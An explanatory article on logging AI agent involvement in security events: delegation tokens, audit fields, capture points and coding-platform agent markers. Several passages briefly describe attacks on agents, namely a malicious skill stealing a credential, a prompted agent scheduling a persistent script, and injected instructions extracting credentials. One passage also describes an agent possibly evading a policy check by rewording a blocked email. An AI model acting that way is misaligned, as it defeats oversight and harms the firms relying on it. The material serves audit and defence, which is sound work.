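# Recording AI involvement in security logs: which model acted, in what context, how far, and on whose authority

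## What ordinary logs miss when an AI takes part in an action

Security telemetry is the stream of event records that systems send to the people and tools that watch for attacks and faults. A laptop sends a record when somebody signs in, a firewall when somebody changes a rule, and a payment service when a request fails. AI systems now propose security measures and carry out some of them, often under an employee's login. The record usually contains only the name of the account that acted, so readers can no longer assume that the action came from a person or a program following fixed instructions. Recording AI involvement means adding whether an AI took part, which model it was, what material it worked from, how its output turned into an action, and who let that action take effect.

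### Logs, traces and audit records

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) defines a log as a record of the events that occur within an organization's computing assets. An event is any observable occurrence in those assets, and each log entry describes one event. The guide is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is still reviewing public comments on it, according to NIST's *Log Management* page. Security staff, system administrators and incident response teams use logs to catch intrusions, fraud and policy violations soon after they happen, and later to do forensic work and audits. Much of this analysis is automated. Detection tools scan entries as they arrive and raise an alert when a pattern looks suspicious.

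OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies tools for instrumenting software, notes in its *Observability primer* that log messages need not belong to any particular user request and usually lack context, such as where a call came from. A trace supplies some of that context by recording the path of a single request through several services. It consists of spans, each of which covers one unit of work. When a customer loads a web page, for example, the request may pass through a gateway, a backend service and a database, and each step produces a span. Engineers use traces mainly to find slow or broken steps, which a trace can show without identifying anyone.

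An audit record exists to serve as evidence. One definition under NIST's *audit log* glossary entry is "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". NIST's *audit trail* entry asks for more, namely a chronological record from which a reader can reconstruct the activities that led to an operation, from inception to result. NIST also publishes a catalogue of security controls, and the control AU-3 lists what each audit record must establish. As Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page reproduces it, the list has six items:

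- the type of event
- when it occurred
- where it occurred
- its source
- its outcome
- the identity of any individuals, subjects, objects or entities associated with it

None of the six mentions AI. A generous reader could argue that a model that proposed an action is an "entity" associated with the event, so its name belongs in the record. Even then, the wording wouldn't require the record to show whether the model proposed the action, executed it, or summarized an alert that had no bearing on it.

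### How agents and people drop out of the record

An agent is an AI model that can call tools and so change things outside the conversation, which a chatbot that only writes text cannot do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, distinguishes agents by their ability to act on decisions made while the model is running. Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand.

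A model only produces output, some of which requests a tool in an agreed format. The software around the model, called the harness, reads that request, calls the tool and passes the result back to the model. The harness usually writes the log as well, so the record of what an agent did tends to come from the same software that ran it.

The central problem comes from how services recognize callers. A user signs in and receives a token, a piece of data that proves to other services who is calling. When the user asks an agent to do something, the harness attaches the user's token to the call. The receiving service validates the token and logs the user's name, the only name it received. According to South, the resulting entry often can't be distinguished from one for an action the user took directly, which the paper calls "a black hole for accountability and forensics". South proposes a credential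 that carries the agent's identity alongside the user's.

Logs can just as easily omit the person who made the request. Many organizations run agents under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which invokes a tool that calls another agent. Tallam argues that existing authorization engines reduce this sequence to one member, typically the most recent caller. Tallam works for a vendor and proposes a replacement, so the description may be somewhat unfair to existing products. But the same reduction is easy to see in any log that lists a service account with no person attached. Such a log records only one link of the responsibility chain, which is the whole sequence from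 the requesting person through agents and tools to the effect.

Better credentials do not help when the AI only gives advice. In *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, Zeltser describes an AI tool that recommends an action and an employee who carries it out. The AI never touches the target system, so that system's log correctly records a human action. Any record of the conversation with the AI is usually stored elsewhere, with no link to the action. Zeltser cites a list of top risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, which describes an agent in this position as an untraceable influence on the human who performs the final, audited step. He gives no figures for how often this happens, but he worries that investigators reading such a log will attribute the AI's decision to the employee.

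The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Eighty-five percent said their organizations use agents in production, and half reported security or monitoring agents. Forty-three percent use shared service accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds from the same survey that 36% give an agent its own identity and 12% are unsure how their systems represent agents. Organizations often mix these arrangements.

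The survey's headline figure, that 68% cannot clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity, deserves more caution. Security Point Break (2026) gives this as the share who cannot "very clearly" tell the two apart, so it probably includes people who can tell them apart fairly well. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The answers about accounts seem more reliable because they concern how a system is set up rather than how clear someone feels about it.

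The problem grew in 2025 and 2026 for understandable reasons, though a single survey cannot measure that growth. Developers gained a common way to connect models to outside tools, the Model Context Protocol, which South describes as the leader in adoption and whose initial design did not include authentication. Organizations then put agents to work on production systems, and 73% of those surveyed expected agents to become very important or critical to them within a year. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST (2026) asked organizations, among other things, how to identify, authorize and audit agents.

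According to a later NIST post that draws on the replies, many of the challenges have troubled identity management for decades. That is true of shared accounts, which concealed individual people long before they concealed agents, but it is less clearly true when a log correctly names a person who took a few seconds to accept a machine's proposal.

### A constructed incident

The following incident is constructed, and the payments firm where it takes place is invented.

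At 02:14 a security assistant, an AI agent that examines alerts and suggests responses, proposes disabling twelve service accounts. Ruiz, the analyst on duty, accepts the whole batch after nine seconds. At 02:16 an automated playbook, a prepared sequence of response steps, blocks a subnet (a range of network addresses) based on the same assistant's verdict. Nobody is asked to approve the block, and payments stop.

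The ordinary log holds two lines. Slightly simplified, they look like this:

```
02:14  user: ruiz              disabled 12 accounts     success
02:16  user: service account   changed firewall rule    success
```

Both lines are accurate, but a colleague who reads the log the next morning will form a wrong picture, in which Ruiz disabled a dozen accounts in the middle of the night and some unrelated automation changed the firewall two minutes later. Neither line mentions the assistant, so the colleague can't see that the two changes had a common source. The log also doesn't record when the proposal appeared on Ruiz's screen, so the colleague can't see that Ruiz accepted it nine seconds later. That is less than a second per account, which matters a great deal in judging how much weight to give Ruiz's acceptance. The two lines also don't show which change stopped the payments, or whether both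 were needed.

Five fields in the action record would close most of these gaps. The action record is the log entry, or linked set of entries, that describes one action and the AI's part in it.

| What the two lines leave open | Field | What the field holds |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ruiz carry out the change at 02:14, or did software do it in Ruiz's name? | Origin | It names who or what carried out the action: a person, an agent, or an agent acting for a named person. |
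| Which AI reached the verdict behind both changes? | Model identity | It gives the exact model version that answered, with the configuration it ran under. |
| What material lay behind that verdict? | Context identifier | It is a key that links the action to the conversation, documents and earlier steps that preceded it. |
| Did somebody take up a suggestion, or did the output take effect by itself? | Influence mode | It describes how the AI's output entered the action, for example suggested and accepted, or applied automatically. |
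| Whose decision was it? | Final authority | It names the person or written policy whose decision let the action take effect. |

The incident shows why influence mode and final authority need separate fields, even though they may seem to overlap. At 02:14 the mode is "suggested and accepted" and the final authority is Ruiz. At 02:16 the mode is "applied automatically", which doesn't identify the final authority. Somebody at the firm must have approved a policy that lets the playbook change the firewall unattended. An investigator who has only the mode knows that no person intervened at 02:16, but still has to find out who approved that policy.

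### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people tend to use interchangeably when they discuss what a log is for. Accountability is the goal, which is that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system has auditability when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

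The payments firm has investigators and a log, so it can start auditing in the morning. But it lacks auditability, which the investigators can't supply then, however diligent they are.

Suppose the firm has a rule that a person must approve any firewall change an AI proposes. The log doesn't show whether the change at 02:16 complied, because it doesn't record that an AI was behind the change and has no field for an approval. Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a third possible outcome alongside "comply" and "violate". They prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the entries that could bear on the rule contains that field, the outcome is undecidable however many events the record holds. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it means the firm could double the volume of its firewall logs and still be unable to tell whether the change complied.

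A log can also mislead even when it includes every action the agent completed. In an example from the same paper, an agent queries customer records and sends an email for a human operator, and the recipient later reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The log shows the auditor the query and the email, but not that a policy check blocked a different email the agent first tried to send, or that the agent then changed the content and a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, the auditor cannot tell whether the email was sent on the first attempt or the agent got around the policy by retrying.

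Nian and colleagues argue that switching on existing tracing tools is not enough, because a dashboard can record prompts and tool names while leaving out approvals, the caller's identity, and any protection against later changes to the record. They seem right. A firm can add these to its traces, but a trace that engineers set up to find slow steps will not include them unless someone deliberately adds them.

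Their main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is nearly true by definition given how they define the terms. In the everyday sense, a firm can hold someone accountable without any evidence, and many have at least decided who that would be. Help Net Security reports that when an agent does something unintended, the security or IT department answers for it at 28% of the organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey, the developers or engineers at 25%, and the product or business owner at 18%. Assigning responsibility this way doesn't establish what went wrong.

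*Auditable Agents* makes the more substantive claim that most agent systems today lack auditability, but its evidence for this is indirect. The evidence includes 617 security findings from a scan of six open-source agent projects. Nian and colleagues use these findings as a proxy, reasoning that a system with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They acknowledge that they built the scanner themselves, examined no commercial deployments, and have not yet taken an audit of a deployed system to a verdict.

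## Choosing which actions to record and where to capture them

It is safer to start by listing the questions an investigator must be able to answer from the record, then work out which fields each answer depends on, and only then decide which software should capture them. Logging more of everything won't help the payments firm in the constructed incident if the extra entries lack those fields.

### From questions to fields

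Suppose no account may be disabled without a person's prior approval. To check whether this rule was followed for one disabled account, an investigator needs answers to five questions.

| Question | Field |
|---|---|
| Which account did the action disable? | Target account |
| When did the change take effect? | Time of the change |
| Who approved it? | Approver, with "nobody" as a possible value |
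| When did that person approve it? | Time of the approval |
| Did the approval cover this account? | An identifier that appears in both the approval and the change |

The approval time is easy to get wrong. In the constructed incident, the log gives times only to the minute, so an entry for Ruiz's acceptance would read 02:14, the same as the change, and nobody could tell which came first. Recording seconds helps if the clocks on both systems agree. The telemetry events documented by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, include a counter that puts the events of one session in order without relying on a clock. The shared identifier matters because Ruiz may approve several actions in a night, and approval for one account doesn't cover another.

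Nian and colleagues prove their result about missing fields for structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields. Such a rule is decidable only if the record preserves every field the rule requires, across all the steps that could bear on it, approvals included. If even one required field is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", however many entries the log has. One omission can also affect a whole class of rules. Without an approver field, for example, a log can't show whether the firm followed its approval rules for disabling accounts, changing the firewall or sending out customer data.

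The proof is short because it depends mostly on a strict reading of the word "required". A record can sometimes prove a violation even with a field missing. Suppose the rule also says that the approver must be a manager, and the log doesn't record job titles. If the approval came an hour after the change, the firm broke the rule whatever the approver's job was. The missing title matters only when the approval came in time. But someone designing a log can't know beforehand which case will come up, so the strict reading seems right for that purpose.

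The fields must also come from related entries. R pools fields from different steps, so without the shared identifier, an approver's name from one entry and an approval time from an unrelated entry would satisfy the condition without answering the question.

This method does not work at all for some rules. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. A firm can keep the full text of every message, but somebody still has to read it and judge whether it breaks the rule.

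### Events that logs tend to lose

Nian and colleagues recommend recording tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, where one agent hands a task to another. They do not ask for a record of everything that happens inside the model. Each entry needs enough content to reconstruct the action. If a log records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, a reader can tell little more than that the call happened.

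Most of these events leave some trace because they succeed. Logs more often lose unsuccessful attempts: calls blocked by a policy check, retries, rejected suggestions, and fallbacks, where the software switches to another tool or model after a failure. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding tasks. When a model's reply contained several tool calls, or one with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and the saved records looked complete.

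In the previous section's example, a person approved an email after a policy check had blocked an earlier version. The agent may have removed the customer's details, which may be what the firm wants, or it may have evaded the check by keeping the details and changing only the phrase that triggered it. An auditor needs both versions and the name of the rule that blocked the first to tell which happened. It would also help to record whether the approver knew about the block, since a person who saw only the second version made a less informed decision.

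Rejected suggestions also matter because they help show whether an acceptance was a judgement or a habit. Ruiz's acceptance at 02:14 looks more like a judgement if Ruiz turned down a third of the assistant's proposals over the past month than if Ruiz accepted every one. A log that records only accepted proposals can't show which of these happened.

Capturing these events is feasible. The telemetry that Anthropic documents records each decision to accept or reject a tool call and the source of that decision, which distinguishes a configuration setting from a user's refusal. It also numbers the attempts when the software retries a request, so a second attempt with no first attempt in the log reveals a gap. Without such a marker, an auditor who finds no retry in the log can't tell whether none took place or the software failed to log it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start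 and end of each phase and treat the matter as an open problem.

### Where to capture an action

An action passes through several pieces of software between a model's output and the resulting change to a system, and each can record it.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | What the person saw, for how long, and whether they accepted, edited or rejected it | Actions that run without asking anyone, and whether an accepted action worked | Changes to every product in which people receive AI suggestions |
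| Harness | Prompts, model replies, tool calls and retries | What a script does once it starts, and anything the developer chose not to save | Little effort to switch on, but a growing store of sensitive text |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Each call's tool, arguments and the decision to allow or block it | Calls that take another route | A short delay on every call, and one more service to keep running |
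| Authorization server | Who gave which agent permission to do what, and until when | What the agent did with the permission | Work to connect each agent and service |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those a script starts | Work on machines the firm doesn't control | A few percent of running time, and privileged software on each machine |
| Target system | The change that took effect, by whatever route the request came | Attempts that something blocked earlier, and usually the AI's part | Little, if the log exists, though adding a field may depend on the vendor |

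In the constructed incident, only the user interface could have recorded that the proposal was on Ruiz's screen for nine seconds. The firewall change at 02:16 could not have been captured there, because the playbook ran without an approval prompt.

The harness can record more of what happened than any other single point, so most firms will probably start there. Products differ in what they record. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no explicit trail of security events in 40% of the projects it examined and structured audit records in 20%. According to Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, telemetry from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is off until somebody enables it, and even then it leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default. A firm that enabled telemetry but kept the other defaults might learn that an agent called a tool for disabling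 accounts but not which account was involved, and it would still be unable to evaluate the approval rule.

A harness can also run commands before the model has seen anything. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes a malicious skill, a package of instructions and commands that an agent loads for a task. While the harness was preparing the prompt, one of the skill's commands sent a login credential to an attacker. The model later refused to run the skill. A log of the model's inputs and outputs could therefore show a successful refusal even though the credential had already been stolen. All three authors work for Datadog, which sells monitoring for agents, but its researchers reproduced the attack in a controlled test.

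A gateway keeps its record outside the harness. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design that sends details of the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine, then logs every call with the engine's decision and an identifier that links it to related events. The arguments are essential because a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running is harmless in most uses, but shuts the service down if the number is set to zero.

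Agents can bypass a gateway. Levine and colleagues found applications inside Datadog that contacted model providers directly instead of using the approved gateway. That gateway controlled access to models rather than tools, but an agent with a working password for the target system can bypass a tool gateway in the same way. A firm can reduce the risk by making its important systems refuse requests that don't come through the gateway.

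An authorization server, which issues permissions to agents and records them as grants, captures less of the agents' activity. Nian and colleagues point out that delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorization. A grant may show that Ruiz gave the assistant one hour's permission to disable accounts, but not how many it disabled, if any.

### Capture at the operating-system level

Scripts are the hardest case for a harness or gateway, because a single tool call can start a program that does hundreds of things. Researchers have tried to follow these with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to read the traffic between an agent and its model before encryption and after decryption, and to watch the programs, files and connections that follow. It links an action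 to a model's reply by checking whether the agent or one of its descendant processes started the program, whether the action came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether names or commands from the reply reappear in the action. Across three coding tasks, each run three times with the tool and three times without, it added an average of 2.9% to the running time.

This works poorly when an action takes effect later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The system's scheduler then starts the script, possibly after the agent has exited. The harness log contains the scheduling but not the later run. An ordinary system monitor detects the run and can trace the file to the agent's process, but not to the request behind it. AgentSight doesn't record the run, because the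 scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent.

AgentLoupe deals with this by giving each new prompt a number and attaching that number to whatever the agent touches. When the agent writes a file, the file carries the number, and a program that later opens or runs the file inherits it. In the test, this connected the scheduled script's network connection to the conversation that had produced the script. The tracking made the three test tasks take 4.5% to 8.0% longer.

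Bao and colleagues' result is promising, but they tested only two attacks and have not measured how often the labels spread to unrelated activity or miss a real connection. A wrong label in a security log could be worse than no label, because it would attribute activity to a conversation that didn't cause it. For now, it seems sensible to use this kind of capture on machines where agents run their own scripts, and to treat a label as a lead that needs confirmation.

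For the account rule, a firm could do without any of this. The target system can record the account and the time of the change, the user interface or authorization server can record the approval, and a gateway can attach the same identifier to both. Tallam proposes a similar scheme on a larger scale, in which one evidence record joins a decision to its effects on the network, identity systems, machines and data. If the firm keeps the gateway's record separate from the harness's, the gateway can also serve as a second writer when somebody needs to test the record for completeness.

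### What it costs to check each call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a tool that intercepts an agent's calls before they run, and reports a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds. Nian and colleagues cite this figure to answer the common objection that recording at a gateway will slow everything down. Two of the three *AEGIS* authors also worked on *Auditable Agents*.

A test on a local installation timed the checks on 1,000 consecutive tool calls. Each timing covered extracting the call's contents, sending them to the checking service and back, classifying the risk, and applying the policies. Half the checks took longer than 8.3 milliseconds, one in twenty longer than 14.7, and one in a hundred longer than 23.1. A model's reply typically takes between one and thirty seconds, so few users would notice the delay. If the assistant in the constructed incident made a separate call for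 each of the twelve accounts, checking all twelve calls would take about a tenth of a second.

The figure comes from a local installation, which avoids most network delay. The list of timed steps also doesn't mention signing the record or writing it to storage, although the tool does both. Those steps need not be slow. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for adding one entry to a hash-chained log, in which each entry depends on the one before, but that is a different system running in the kernel. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 trials for a system that authorizes calls and produces a signed audit record, which would add only about 5% to a one-second reply.

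Waiting for human approval causes far more delay than recording. When the tool in *AEGIS* holds a risky call, the agent stops and checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. The tool also misjudged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries that resembled an attack. A security team that held every call for approval would lose time during a real attack. But a firm can record every call and hold only a few, so the delay from approvals is a poor argument against recording.

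### Before, during and after an action

Nian and colleagues sort the available methods by when they apply, into detect, enforce and recover. Detection happens before deployment, when somebody scans the code and settings for gaps, such as an email tool that writes no log or a database query with no place to attach an approval. The scan can't show what the agent will do later, but a missing field is easiest to discover at this stage. Enforcement happens while the agent runs. A gateway that checks a call can block it, ask a person, and record the outcome in the same step.

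Recovery means reconstructing events afterwards from whatever evidence survives. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, which lets an auditor with the right key later identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the figure fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most about 4% for the other methods they tested. The signal must be added when the text is generated, so even this form of recovery requires preparation, and it can't show whether anyone followed a rule.

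Recovery also can't restore a field that no system captured and that left no other trace. If the payments firm in the constructed incident never recorded when the proposal appeared on Ruiz's screen, analysis the next morning can't recover the nine seconds. Signing the log that morning could protect it from later changes, but wouldn't show that it had stayed the same overnight.

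## Recording who acted: a person, an agent, or an agent acting for a person

An account name alone can't show whether an action was taken by a person, an agent, or an agent acting for a named person. In the constructed incident, "ruiz" could mean Ruiz or the security assistant using Ruiz's login, and the service account could belong to an agent or to an old script with no AI.

Recording two names, the subject and the actor, solves most of this problem. The subject is the party whose permission was used, and the actor is the party that used it.

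| Origin | Subject | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Ruiz | Ruiz, working through an ordinary program such as an admin console |
| An agent | The assistant | The assistant |
| An agent acting for a named person | Ruiz | The assistant |

A log needs to record who took each action and on whose behalf. Labelling each agent once isn't enough because, as South points out, an agent can alternate between working independently and acting for a user. An assistant might scan alerts all night with its own permissions and then disable accounts for Ruiz, so a single label would misdescribe some of its actions.

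### How a token names both the person and the agent

Most proposals for recording both names build on OAuth, a widely used framework that lets a person give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how an agent would use it. At the payments firm, the steps would look like this:

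1. The assistant sends Ruiz's browser to the firm's authorization server. Ruiz signs in there and approves the access. (A click in the assistant's own window would not be enough by itself.)
2. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the assistant through the browser.
3. The assistant presents the code and proves its own identity with its own credential, which should be short-lived and tied to a cryptographic key.
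4. The authorization server issues an access token, and the assistant shows this token to the service that manages accounts.

The assistant never receives Ruiz's password. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials, because an attacker who slips instructions into the model's input could get it to disclose them. The surrounding software has to hold the credentials instead.

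A token consists of named statements called claims. In the scheme above, the `client_id` claim names the agent and the `sub` claim, short for subject, names the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, provides another claim for naming the agent, `act`, short for actor. A program that holds a token for Ruiz sends it to the authorization server with a token for the agent. The server can then issue a new token with Ruiz in `sub` and the agent in `act`.

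Jones and colleagues call this delegation. In what they call impersonation, which their protocol also allows, the new token names only Ruiz, and the receiving service can't distinguish the agent from Ruiz. A firm can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that show only the user.

For one of the twelve accounts in the constructed incident, a delegation token could look like this, leaving out its expiry time and signature:

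```
{
  "iss": "login.payments.example",
  "aud": "accounts.payments.example",
  "sub": "ruiz",
  "client_id": "security-assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "security-assistant-07" },
  "scope": "accounts:disable"
}
```

The `iss` claim names the server that issued the token, `aud` the service that should accept it, and `scope` what it permits. The assistant appears in both `client_id` and `act`, which serve different purposes. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, found that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token. McGuinness proposes that `client_id` identify the registered software and `act` identify whoever is using the permission. If the firm runs ten copies of the assistant under one registration, only `act` tells them apart. The proposal also adds a label for the kind of actor. This would help readers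 who don't know the firm's software, because an admin console has a `client_id` too, and the identifier alone doesn't show which programs are agents.

From that token, the account service could write this line:

```
02:14  subject: ruiz  actor: security-assistant-07  client: security-assistant
       disabled account: billing-export  result: success  request: r-5107
```

The account comes from the request, since the token permits disabling accounts in general and doesn't mention this one. The service doesn't have to write the rest of the line either. It can check every claim in the token and then log only `sub`, which produces the same misleading entry the firm started with. Storing the whole token is a poor solution, because someone who reads the log might be able to reuse it. Kasselman and colleagues follow existing OAuth advice to log the token's identifier or a hash of the token, which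 is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. So an engineer has to decide in advance which claims the service copies into its log.

### The AIMS draft and its seven audit fields

The proposal from Kasselman and colleagues is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products. In September 2026 an IETF working group on the identity of running programs adopted the draft, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims, titled "AI Identity Management System" (AIMS), replaced it.

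The draft is far from a finished standard. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless someone renews it. Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a "MUST" in an Internet-Draft binds only software that claims to follow that draft and creates no legal duty.

The July 2026 version requires every audit event to record at least the following, and Zhao counts seven minimum fields in the September version as well:

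- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system that delegated to it, when there is one
- the resource or tool that the agent is accessing
- the action requested, and whether the authorization decision allowed it
- the time, with an identifier that links the request to related ones
- any assessment of the agent's software and surroundings, or of risk, that influenced the decision
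- any later withdrawal or reduction of access, and its cause

The agent's identifier and the delegating user together show where an action originated. If the log names a user, the agent acted for that person. An empty user field could mean either that the agent acted by itself or that a service along the way dropped the name. It would be safer to write "none" when the agent has no user, so that a blank always indicates a fault.

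The identifier has to keep its meaning as long as anyone reads the log. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, stable for the lifetime of that agent's identity. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies AIMS to platforms that host many agents for each customer, and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reuses. If the payments firm retired assistant 07 and gave its number to a new agent, last year's entries for 07 would appear to describe the new agent.

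Zhao's main criticism of the seven minimum fields is that they require the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. In Zhao's hypothetical teaching case, a law firm's agent is allowed to read one matter folder and email documents from it. With only the minimum fields, sending a document to the client's outside counsel and sending it to a press address could produce log entries that differ only in their time and identifier.

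The criticism seems right, though the list is a minimum and a firm can add to it. The list may leave arguments out because they often contain personal data, and a log that stores all of them becomes sensitive. A firm can avoid this by storing only the arguments its rules depend on.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record cryptographically tied to the exact bytes of the request the server authorized, and a paired record covering the request the agent then sent. Comparing the two would show whether the recipient changed after approval. If the records contain only hashes, an investigator still needs a copy of the request to identify the recipient. The proposal comes from one person at a company, Keel API, and no working group has to adopt it.

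### How coding platforms mark agents

GitHub, where developers store code and review each other's changes, already puts three markers for agents in its audit log. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with GitHub's controls and the vendors' terms. It reports that GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the fields for each kind of event but doesn't define the markers. A separate GitHub page, *Agentic audit log events*, defines two of the three.

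| Field | GitHub's definition | Where the field lists include it |
|---|---|---|
| `actor_is_agent` | Whether the actor is an AI agent | Many kinds of event |
| `agent_session_id` | An identifier for the agent session that generated the event | One kind of event, the creation of a pull request |
| `actor_is_bot` | None on either page | Many kinds of event |

For events that agents generate, GitHub also defines a `user` field that identifies the person who initiated the event. Unlike the payments firm's log, a single entry can therefore show both that an agent acted and for whom.

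Developers have used bots for a decade, for example to update software libraries according to fixed rules. An investigator can't tell from GitHub's documentation whether `actor_is_bot` covers only those bots or also service accounts and AI agents. GitHub also lists `actor_is_bot` without `actor_is_agent` for some events, such as a change to a spending limit.

Farrag and Saber read documentation rather than logs, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. When other readers rechecked eight of their claims that something was undocumented, five were wrong. The claim that `actor_is_bot` has no definition wasn't among those eight, but it's best to say only that Farrag and Saber didn't find one on the two pages they checked.

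The code itself carries another record of origin. A developer saves changes as a commit, which names an author, and opens a pull request to ask for the changes to be merged into the main code. Coding agents fill in the author in opposite ways:

- GitHub's Copilot names the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. It signs the commit and links it to the log of the agent's session.
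- Devin, from the company Cognition, commits under the name of a bot. Comments that a user writes through its review interface appear under that user's GitHub identity.
- Anthropic's Claude Code adds the model as co-author in a line at the end of the commit message, which normally leaves the person as author. When it replies to review comments, it posts under the person's account, with a label in the text of the reply.

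An investigator who searches for commits with an agent as author would find Copilot's and Devin's work but miss Claude Code's. Searching for co-authors wouldn't fix this, because in Copilot's commits the co-author is the human. There is no shared convention for recording an agent's involvement. Farrag and Saber found that Git, the software underneath GitHub, defines how to add lines like the co-author line to a commit message but defines no such line for agents.

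Because Copilot's arrangement identifies both the agent and the person who gave it the task, GitHub can stop that person from approving the resulting pull request. If the agent had worked under the person's name without any marker, GitHub could still have blocked that approval, but a colleague reviewing the change would not have known that an agent wrote it.

Cursor, another coding tool, has the strongest proof of identity among the four. Its cloud agents sign every commit with a key kept in dedicated hardware, and GitHub then shows a badge confirming that the commit came from Cursor. The signature doesn't show whether a person or the agent wrote the change, and Farrag and Saber found no statement of which one Cursor lists as the author.

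Cursor's agents can also obtain tokens that expire after five minutes and that any outside service can check against published keys. Each token identifies one run of a cloud agent, which is more precise than the badge. But any program on the agent's virtual machine can request a token if it can reach the component that issues them, so a script that the agent downloaded could obtain the same proof as the agent. The token accompanies requests to other services and never becomes part of the commit. Its short lifetime limits what a thief can do with it and doesn't harm the log, as long as the receiving service recorded which run the token identified.

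### When one agent calls another

Delegation can continue past the first agent. Suppose that Ruiz asks a planning agent to deal with an intrusion, and the planning agent passes part of the job to an agent that manages accounts. Token exchange allows one `act` claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "ruiz",
  "act": {
    "sub": "account-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer claim names the agent making the current call, and the inner claim names the agent that called that agent. Ruiz remains the subject throughout. If the account service copies the whole structure into its log, a reader can reconstruct the chain of responsibility from a single entry.

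Nothing guarantees that the structure survives. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking the path. An earlier IETF draft of theirs describes the earlier actors in such a token as "informational only". An authorization server in another department could issue the account agent a new token that omits the planning agent. The new token would be valid, and the account service could not detect the omission.

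Prasad and colleagues propose six formats for the chain. They differ in whether the path is only declared or can also be verified, and in whether the receiving service sees all of it, part of it or only the current actor. Some formats hide part of the path, partly for privacy, since a supplier may not need to know the names of the firm's internal agents. But the supplier's log then contains only part of the chain, and an investigator has to match it to the firm's own records using a shared identifier.

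Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for this purpose within a single organization. Each token works for only one transaction and carries a unique identifier from one internal service to the next. Kasselman and colleagues also warn against letting a tool pass on the token it received from an agent, mainly because more copies of a token mean more chances to steal it. Passing on the token also makes the log inaccurate, since the last service would record the agent as the caller when the tool made the call.

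Recording who an agent is acting for is harder when it serves a team. An agent in a shared chat channel may take instructions from several people with different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that supports this. The `sub` claim can name only one of them. A firm could require the agent to obtain a separate token for each request, but that doesn't help when two people make a single request together.

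### How the record of origin fails

Shared accounts are the most familiar reason logs fail to show who acted. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the mail gateway shows that four emails with attachments left the agent's account, but the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The authorization server has no recorded permission that matches the fourth email, but that doesn't show who sent it. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who the sender was.

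This failure is easy to prevent. Giving the agent an account that no person could use would rule out one of the three explanations. Yet the Cloud Security Alliance survey found that shared service accounts for agents are common.

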